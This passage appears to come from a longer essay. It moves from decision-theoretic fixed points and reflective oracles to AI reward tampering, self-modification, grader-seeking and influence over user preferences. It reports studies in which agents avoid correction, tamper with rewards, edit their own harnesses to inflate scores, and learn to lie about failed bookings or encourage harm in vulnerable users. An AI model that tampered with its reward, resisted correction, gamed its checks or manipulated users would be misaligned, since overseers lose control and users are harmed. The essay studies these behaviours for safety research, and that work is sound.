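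A Mean Demon predicts your act and punishes you if it is right, taking 50 for Act 1 and 100 for Act 2. Neither act is ratifiable, because once you are certain you will do one, the other looks better. If q is the probability you give to doing Act 1, Act 1 looks worth −50q and Act 2 looks worth −100(1 − q). Act 1 looks better at q = 0.5, and Act 2 looks better at q = 0.8. If you keep shifting q toward the better-looking act in small enough steps, it settles at two thirds, where both acts look worth about −33.

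*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) argues that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. Arntzenius and David Wallace defend a form of causal decision theory in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, like the one at two thirds. Critics have raised several objections.

- A mixed state of mind is not an act. The man in Damascus must eventually either leave or stay, and the theory doesn't tell him which to do.
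- The calculated value differs from the result he should expect. If the Mean Demon is always right, someone who chooses Act 1 two thirds of the time loses about 67 on average, not 33. A causal decision theorist can reply that the demon has already made its prediction, so no change of mind would affect it.
- Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility.

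Joyce still treats deliberation as a process but rejects the ban on choices a person can foresee regretting. In some strange situations, a person will regret whatever they do, and causal decision theory can still give the right advice. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* likewise denies that unstable decisions are a problem for the theory. On this view, the man may go to either city, which is sensible if neither is safer. But the view makes deliberation a test of his beliefs and gives him little help in choosing.

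Skyrms also found that self-knowledge can lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent knows that it will choose whatever maximises its expected utility when it finishes deliberating, and knows how it will break any ties. Skyrms proved that the agent must then be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. In the Mean Demon problem, it has a ratifiable act only if it can randomise. If it can't, it can't know both of these things about itself.

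### Programs that ask about their own output

A program written to predict its own output runs into a similar problem. If it runs a copy of itself, the copy runs another copy, and the process never ends. If some other procedure could correctly predict every program's output, a program could call that procedure on itself and then output something different, which would contradict the prediction.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by letting some answers be random. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Here a program submits a program M, which may be itself, and a probability p. The oracle's answer, O(M, p), must follow three rules:

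- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every program that is sure to finish and output 0 or 1, including programs that consult the oracle.

Suppose a program M calls O(M, 0.5), which asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 more than half the time, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below ½, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making x equal to 1. If x were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making x equal to 0. Only x = ½ is consistent. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer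 at random in a tie. An oracle that had to give a fixed answer would be wrong about M whichever answer it gave.

A program that repeats the oracle's answer has three consistent values of x: 0, ½ and 1. The two programs therefore have the same fixed points as the two agents at the start of this section.

To choose between acts 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1, an agent can consult the oracle about a program E that outputs 1 with probability

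½ + ½(expected utility of act 1 − expected utility of act 0).

This is above ½ exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent queries O(E, ½) and takes the act it returns. The expected-utility calculation may involve the agent's own program or other agents that use the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the book's compiler predicts the man in Damascus by running his program. Let act 1 be going to Aleppo, and let x be the probability that he goes. E then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, so x must be ½, as it was for the contrary program. The oracle answers each call independently, so the compiler's run may pick a different city from the one the man goes to, and he survives half the time. His estimate of a 50% chance of surviving is now correct, but the problem has changed, because the compiler knows only the man's probabilities,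 whereas in the original story the book almost always names the right city.

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a possible oracle by two lists of probabilities, one for its answers and one for the programs' outputs. They define a map from each pair of lists to all the pairs that the rules would permit in response. A fixed point of this map gives a reflective oracle. The lists are infinite, so the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem applies only if the oracle can answer randomly. At a tie, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, which fills what would otherwise be a gap in the map's graph.

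The theorem doesn't determine which reflective oracle the agents consult. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach their answers through repeated revisions. But it describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. If two agents both gain by choosing the same act, one reflective oracle may lead both to choose L while another leads both to choose R. Agents that consult different oracles could then choose different acts, even though each oracle is consistent.

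## Agents that can change their own reward

Agents in psychological games can change their expectations, but not the rule that turns choices and expectations into payoffs. For an AI trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding rule is the reward function, the program that scores the AI's behaviour. This program is code on a computer, so a capable agent may find a way to edit it, although textbooks usually treat it as fixed.

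Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at time t as

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the parameters of the reward function, the numbers that determine what it rewards. An action can change the next state, the next parameters or both. The agent can therefore raise its reward by bringing about a state that scores well or by changing which states score well. The designer cares about R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* stands for the intended parameters, but the agent receives only R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

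Reward tampering means raising the measured reward by changing the reward function, its inputs or the feedback behind it, instead of doing the task. Animals can do it too. In an experiment published in 1954, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and they soon forgot to eat and sleep.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

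Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular square. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user on another square corrects both parameters if the agent passes through that square.

Suppose there is one rock and one diamond to collect. The best behaviour depends on which parameters the agent leaves in place:

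| Rock parameter | Diamond parameter | Best behaviour | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 (the starting values) | collect the rock | 1 |
| −1 | +1 (the intended values) | collect the diamond | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | collect both | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | collect nothing | 0 |

Every row is a fixed point, because the behaviour is right by the standard the agent has left in place. An ordinary reward maximiser chooses the row with the highest reward, so it avoids the user, flips the diamond parameter and collects everything. It loses a few steps of reward on the detour, but gains more than that in a long enough episode.

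Nothing in the mathematics defines this as cheating, because the squares that flip the parameters are part of the environment like any others. The behaviour counts as tampering because the designer relied on the agent not to walk around the user or touch those squares.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing programs that can rewrite their own code. His remedy was a current-reward agent, which judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). At the start of the gridworld, the current-reward agent counts a diamond in the goal area as −1 even if it later changes the parameters, so it gains nothing by flipping them.

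If the reward function changes, the agent starts using the new one. It might push rocks into the goal area for ten steps and then spend the next ten pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of current-reward agent that handle it differently.

- A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. If it met the user, it would go on to collect the diamond and leave the rock, which scores −1 by today's function instead of 1. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and collects rocks. It protects its reward function even from correction.
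- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to protect the function or to change it. It sets out to collect rocks and takes the direct route, which passes the user. The user corrects the parameters, and the agent collects diamonds.

The TI-ignoring agent does what the designer intended, but only because the user happens to be on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks. It would also have no reason to step around a parameter square that lay on its route.

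Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The result for TI-considering agents also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

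### Deceiving the reward function

A current-reward agent can still feed its reward function false information. In a second gridworld, the reward function counts the diamonds that a camera shows in the goal area, and the camera covers only four squares. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens until all four squares appear to contain one, then walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward. Judging the plan by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the function itself never changes.

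Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent with pictures of diamonds on its lens could later remove them, so it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict what it would then see. A reward function based on those beliefs would not count the pictures. But the beliefs may be the internal state of a neural network, and if the reward function decodes some states incorrectly, the agent can earn reward by getting into one of those states.

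### Agents that rewrite their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved three results about when an agent will change its own goal in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's next utility function. A utility function gives every history a value between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1.

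- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best policy is to adopt a function that gives everything a value of 1. This earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes that it will keep following its present plan, whatever it does to itself. All self-modifications therefore look equally good, and it may damage itself by accident.
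- A realistic agent uses its present function and correctly predicts how its modified self would act. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

In the model, the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one would do. The results for ignorant and realistic agents also assume that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world depend on the modifications themselves.

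Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, and from then on it only tries to stop anyone from reversing the change. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because its modified self would no longer try to win. The theorem doesn't stop a realistic agent from altering the chess program to report false victories, because that changes its observations, not its utility function.

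Ignorant agents resemble the TI-ignoring agents of the 2021 paper. The 2016 paper treats their indifference to changes in their goals as a hazard, while the 2021 paper also treats it as a way to keep an agent correctable. Both are right, because an indifferent agent won't resist having its goal repaired, but it also won't take care to protect its goal from damage.

These results describe a map from an agent's current goal to the goal it would choose next. For a realistic agent, every goal is a fixed point, so an agent whose goal is, by mistake, to collect rocks will defend that goal as firmly as it would have defended the right one. An agent's desire to preserve its goal is therefore no evidence that the goal is right. These fixed points are not attracting, so if an accident slightly alters the agent's goal, the agent will protect the altered goal instead of returning to the old one. For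 a hedonistic agent, every starting goal can lead in one step to the function that is always 1.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also resist changes its designers intended. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will try to make itself stop learning. If it is supposed to explore by occasionally trying unpromising actions, it may remove that habit.

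### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The theorems are about agents that maximise reward or utility by definition. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. During training, the reward determines which of a model's computations the algorithm strengthens. The trained model can keep behaviours that used to earn reward without representing reward or pursuing it. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Its argument covers policy-gradient training, not agents that plan with an explicit reward function.

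In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues accept that a trained agent's utility is "a kind of fiction", because the agent receives no rewards after training. They argue that it still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training, so its incentives predict what it will do. But if the agent never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training, its behaviour there would look the same whether or not they are right.

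Turner has since withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, that a model would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably interferes with its reward signal at the expense of its task.

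In the best-known early test, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them an opportunity to rewrite their own reward function. The models tampered with it in 8 of 33,000 trials, which TurnTrout counts as support for the essay. But nobody had trained the models to do this, and neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour.

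In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the evidence for reward hacking, a broader category that includes tampering, as "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They based the rating on Denison's experiment and one other study. Both found reward hacking, but under artificial conditions, and tampering itself was rare. The search for studies to rate ended in August 2025, so the rating doesn't cover the experiments from 2026.

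### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows its developers' wishes and one that pursues reward behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

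They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to adopt whatever programming style they believed the grader preferred. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' sensitivity changed little during training. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not just to the documents.

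The experiment is good evidence against the claim that trained models have no representation of reward. It doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake, because a model might please its grader to protect some other goal. These models also broke a promise in order to do what they thought the grader would reward, but they didn't interfere with the reward signal, which is what Turner's prediction concerns. The late o3 model could therefore be a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense without contradicting that prediction.

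Training a model to cheat makes its behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader prefers. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, this belief shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward, the shift was 86 points.

### Language models in the gridworlds

The rocks-and-diamonds board has a published implementation alongside the test suite for reinforcement learning agents from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each environment in the suite has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended. Çağatan and Zhao (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026) turned nine of the environments into text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. They left out rocks and diamonds, so none of their tests let a model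 edit the reward function directly.

One environment does allow tampering with inputs. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average measured reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The prompt didn't state a goal, so the models had to work out the task from the grid, and some may have used the bucket without understanding what it did.

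An agent can also appear to behave well because it has misunderstood its environment. In a test of whether agents avoid a square that may shut them down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of 41.3, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to pick up. It behaved like a TI-ignoring agent, but a model that understood the square might behave differently.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the measured reward. In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrows in the right direction, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead of completing laps. The two largest models reached a measured reward of about 22, but their hidden score was near zero out of a possible 50 or so. This gap did not exist before training, and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't prevent a similar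 failure in another environment. The models were exploiting a loophole in the reward rather than changing it, since the reward function and its inputs stayed intact.

### Agents that edit their own tests

Some AI systems now improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that runs a model, gives it tools and often scores its work. The system proposes a change, tests the new version and keeps it if it does well. The system may also be able to rewrite the scoring code, so an edit could raise the score by, for example, replacing the recorded accuracy with 100%.

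Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to look for such edits in the published records of five systems:

| System | Rounds of changes with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

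In HyperAgents and DGM, some of these edits were made in the first ten rounds and were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 suspect edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM.

The percentages probably overstate how often these systems cheat. Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven requirements, even if it doesn't raise the score. The requirements include keeping complete records and crediting results to the right source. When the researchers planted edits in real records, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If these false alarms were independent, the auditor would flag at least one edit in about 48% of rounds that contained ten harmless edits. The researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false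 alarms.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found much lower rates with a narrower definition and human checks. Of 2,912 trials with fourteen models, 38 (1.3%) contained an attempt to gain points without doing the intended work. The highest rate for any one model was 5.3%. Some agents tried to tamper with the grader. This never raised a score because the grader ran from its own clean copy of the code, so the agents could change S but not Θ in the formula.

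A designer who can keep the reward function out of reach in this way doesn't need the agent to be indifferent to it. But it is hard to make sure the reward function stays out of reach. For example, OpenAI says that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

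## Goals defined by what a human wants or approves

If an AI's reward is a person's approval, a designer can't simply prevent the AI from influencing that reward, because the AI has to interact with the person to do its job, and its conduct may change what they want. The reaction map here takes the AI's conduct and returns the conduct the person wants after experiencing it.

Suppose an assistant helps a student with programming. If it teaches, the student becomes self-reliant. If it writes the code, the student comes to depend on it. The student rates each exchange out of ten:

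| | Assistant teaches | Assistant writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliant student | 6 | 3 |
| Dependent student | 2 | 9 |

Both habits are fixed points. A self-reliant student prefers lessons, which keep them self-reliant, and a dependent student prefers finished code, which keeps them dependent. An assistant maximizing its total rating over ten exchanges with a student who starts out self-reliant should write the code every time. It gets 3 for the first exchange and 9 for each of the others, a total of 84, compared with 60 for teaching.

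OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since October 2026, the spec's foundation has been faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the example, the student's intent depends on what the assistant has already done.

### Learning a goal while acting on it

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. They define a learning process ρ as a rule that takes a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). Because the history includes the agent's own actions, those actions may affect which goal it learns.

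In one example, a child choosing between banking and medicine lets the first parent they ask decide. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. How much the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would say.

- The process is uninfluenceable if the parents are sure to agree, even if the child doesn't know on what. Asking either one only reveals a fact about the world. Formally, some rule η assigns reward functions to each possible environment μ, and P(R | h, ρ) is the sum over environments of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).
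- It is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. This holds if each parent is independently equally likely to say either career. The child can't push the odds away from 50%, though when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask still decides the career.
- It is riggable if the agent can change that expectation. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent.

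An uninfluenceable process makes the reaction map flat in every possible world. An unriggable one makes it flat only on average, so the AI can still have a reason to manipulate its goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that learns from a coin toss whether its goal is for White or Black to win, and then plays that side. Before the toss, it can reverse which goal it will get, but not which side it will play. Each goal has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. The program should still reverse the goal, because it would then need its own side to lose, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

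### Choosing what is worse by every standard

A riggable process can do more damage by leading the child to make a choice that is worse under both reward functions. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under either function. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker's reward function, instead of 1 under the doctor's. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker's function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

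Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this sacrifice if it maximises the expected value of the reward function it will learn. A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves mixtures of them would lead the best-performing agent to make the sacrifice. An agent with a riggable process may therefore do so only after such a relabelling.

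They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function people will have written in an envelope an hour from now could write its own. If it must instead maximise what they would have written had nobody turned it on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. In general, the designer chooses a default policy π and uses the goal that the agent would have learned by following it:

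P(R | η_π, μ) = the sum over histories h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

Counterfactual oracles use the same idea.

To compare the two kinds of agent, Armstrong and colleagues put the career choice on a board of twelve squares. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. The father stands next to the agent and the mother is two squares away on the other side. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. Judged by that goal, the trained agents scored:

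| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only her actual answer makes banking its goal. In the second, it avoids asking anyone, because while the question is open it gives each career half the weight and the money seems worth 4.9. Hearing "doctor" would lower that value. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although the mother disagrees with him half the time.

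The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the experimenters defined the mother's answer as the correct one. It also assumes that the agent knows what she would have said, or how likely each answer is. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so avoiding rigging requires settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If a user changes their mind because of something the agent did, the counterfactual agent ignores the change, even if it was for the better.

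### Which version of the person counts

Whether a change is for the better depends on who judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, to the state of the world, s. The cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both s and θ, according to a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one version of a person and bad according to another.

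In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. Bob initially wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but once he is a believer he wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards. The numbers alone give no basis for choosing between the standards, because the same numbers could describe an influence that most people would welcome.

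Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets that a designer might choose:

| Target | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Prevents people from changing their minds |
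| Natural | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| Constrained | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step at a time | Misses delayed harm and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct, such as the results of idealised reflection | Somebody has to choose the set |
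| Unambiguous | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

If the student starts out self-reliant, current and final preferences both favour writing the code. Final preferences favour it more strongly, because the student, by then dependent, looks back and gives even the first exchange a 9, for a total of 90. Initial preferences favour teaching, by 60 points to 30. But if the student is already dependent at the start, initial preferences favour writing the code forever.

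An AI that is scored by a person's initial preferences can also be rewarded for influencing that person, which is surprising because the AI gains nothing by changing its own target. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores each step at −10 once he is a poet.

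Limiting how far ahead the AI looks doesn't always help either. With a self-reliant student, teaching earns more than writing the code over one exchange, the same over two, and less over three or more. The AI also needs three steps to gain from changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people whose preferences can change in only one way and can't change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that maximises current preferences over a long enough period will cause the change. A short horizon removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses readers' trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

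The last target in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as that version of the person would judge it. Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. The rule suits cases where a person's possible selves mostly agree, and those are the cases in which the choice of target mattered least anyway.

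Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come closest to using current preferences. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles using final preferences, because people judge a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. The analysis assumes the AI fully knows how people's preferences would change, so better data alone would not remove the difficulty. They doubt that there is a single correct target, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

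### Making preference change the subject

Two papers from 2026 treat AI's influence on preferences as the main thing to govern, instead of a side effect. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. These layers can conflict, they change with age and circumstances, and people form them partly through interaction, including by answering questions about them. Kanwal and Tran want developers to regulate how preferences develop, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, empowering, and acceptable to the person on reflection. These criteria could conflict. A student who depends on the assistant might sincerely endorse the arrangement on reflection, even though it has not empowered them.

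Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the loop directly. A person holds values V, a personal assistant has an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would best suit present circumstances. For one person and one assistant, the rates of change are

V′ = α(M − V) + w(E − V) and M′ = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the person towards its estimate with strength α, the person learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ.

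If the person learns nothing from experience (w = 0), every point where V equals M is a fixed point. An assistant that starts with a mistaken estimate ends up with a correct one, partly by changing the person. When α and λ are equal, V and M converge to the midpoint between their starting values.

When w is above 0 and circumstances change at a steady speed, the person's values lag behind by (α + λ)/(λw) steps' worth of change. With the paper's default settings of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone the assistant doesn't influence. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce it to 24. The gap between the person and the assistant is 1/λ, or 10 steps by default, however strongly the assistant influences the person. The person may therefore go on trusting an assistant that seems to understand them while both fall further behind the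 world.

Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they changed the circumstances suddenly and drastically in one simulation, people under weak influence (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, but those under strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. Much of this result follows from the model's design, because its assistants can only pull people towards values they held earlier. An assistant that told its user how circumstances were changing might have the opposite effect. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that circumstances determine a best set of values, which many people would dispute.

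### Approving actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't plan ahead to collect more approval later.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski compares this design to a current-reward agent, with today's overseer, rather than today's reward function, judging plans. As *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains, a plan to brainwash the overseer would please them afterwards, but it scores badly because the person judging it hasn't been brainwashed yet.

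If the student is the overseer and rates the assistant after careful thought, a self-reliant student prefers a lesson at every exchange. The assistant therefore teaches, even though it could earn 24 more points by making the student dependent. With a dependent student, it writes the code every time. The assistant has no reason to move a student from one fixed point to the other, so self-reliant students are protected but dependent students get no help becoming self-reliant.

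Part of the loop also remains, because each action can change the person who judges the next one. A long series of small steps, each approved at the time, could end somewhere the original overseer would have rejected. The agent wouldn't be aiming for that result, but nothing in the design prevents it. If the overseer rates an action only after experiencing it, the incentive to manipulate returns even for an agent that looks just one step ahead, because a lie or flattery can raise its own rating.

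Demski names two further problems, which the 2026 essay develops. First, a capable AI could consider billions of plans, too many for a human to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute will sometimes be wrong. Second, the overseer's knowledge limits the AI. An AI trying to invent new technology will consider ideas that the overseer has never heard of and can't rate.

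The essay rejects Christiano's methods for solving these problems but treats human pride as a somewhat encouraging example. People who are proud of being honest because someone they admire values honesty usually won't trick that person into thinking they are honest. Imagining that person's reaction puts them off before they act. One commenter objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. The essay doesn't offer a design for an AI that would work this way.

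### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot developers can collect ratings from users cheaply, but these ratings arrive after the chatbot has acted. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, then trained it towards those with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down.

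Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users leaned towards it and liked hearing encouragement. It also learned to say a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and users disliked hearing about errors. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model didn't need a long horizon to learn manipulation.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

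The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

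Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so the experiment shows how a model behaves with such users, not how common they are. Real conversations suggest that the problem isn't confined to simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, leaving them less able to judge or act for themselves. When that potential was moderate or severe, the share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than it was overall, for every type of disempowerment in the study. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore risk rewarding the dependent student's fixed point. The ratings record only what users thought at the time, and some may have changed their minds later.

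Meta already runs this loop at scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 generations of models, Meta used conversations with deployed models to help train later ones, aiming to increase engagement. In week-long controlled tests, seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, the paper's two measures.

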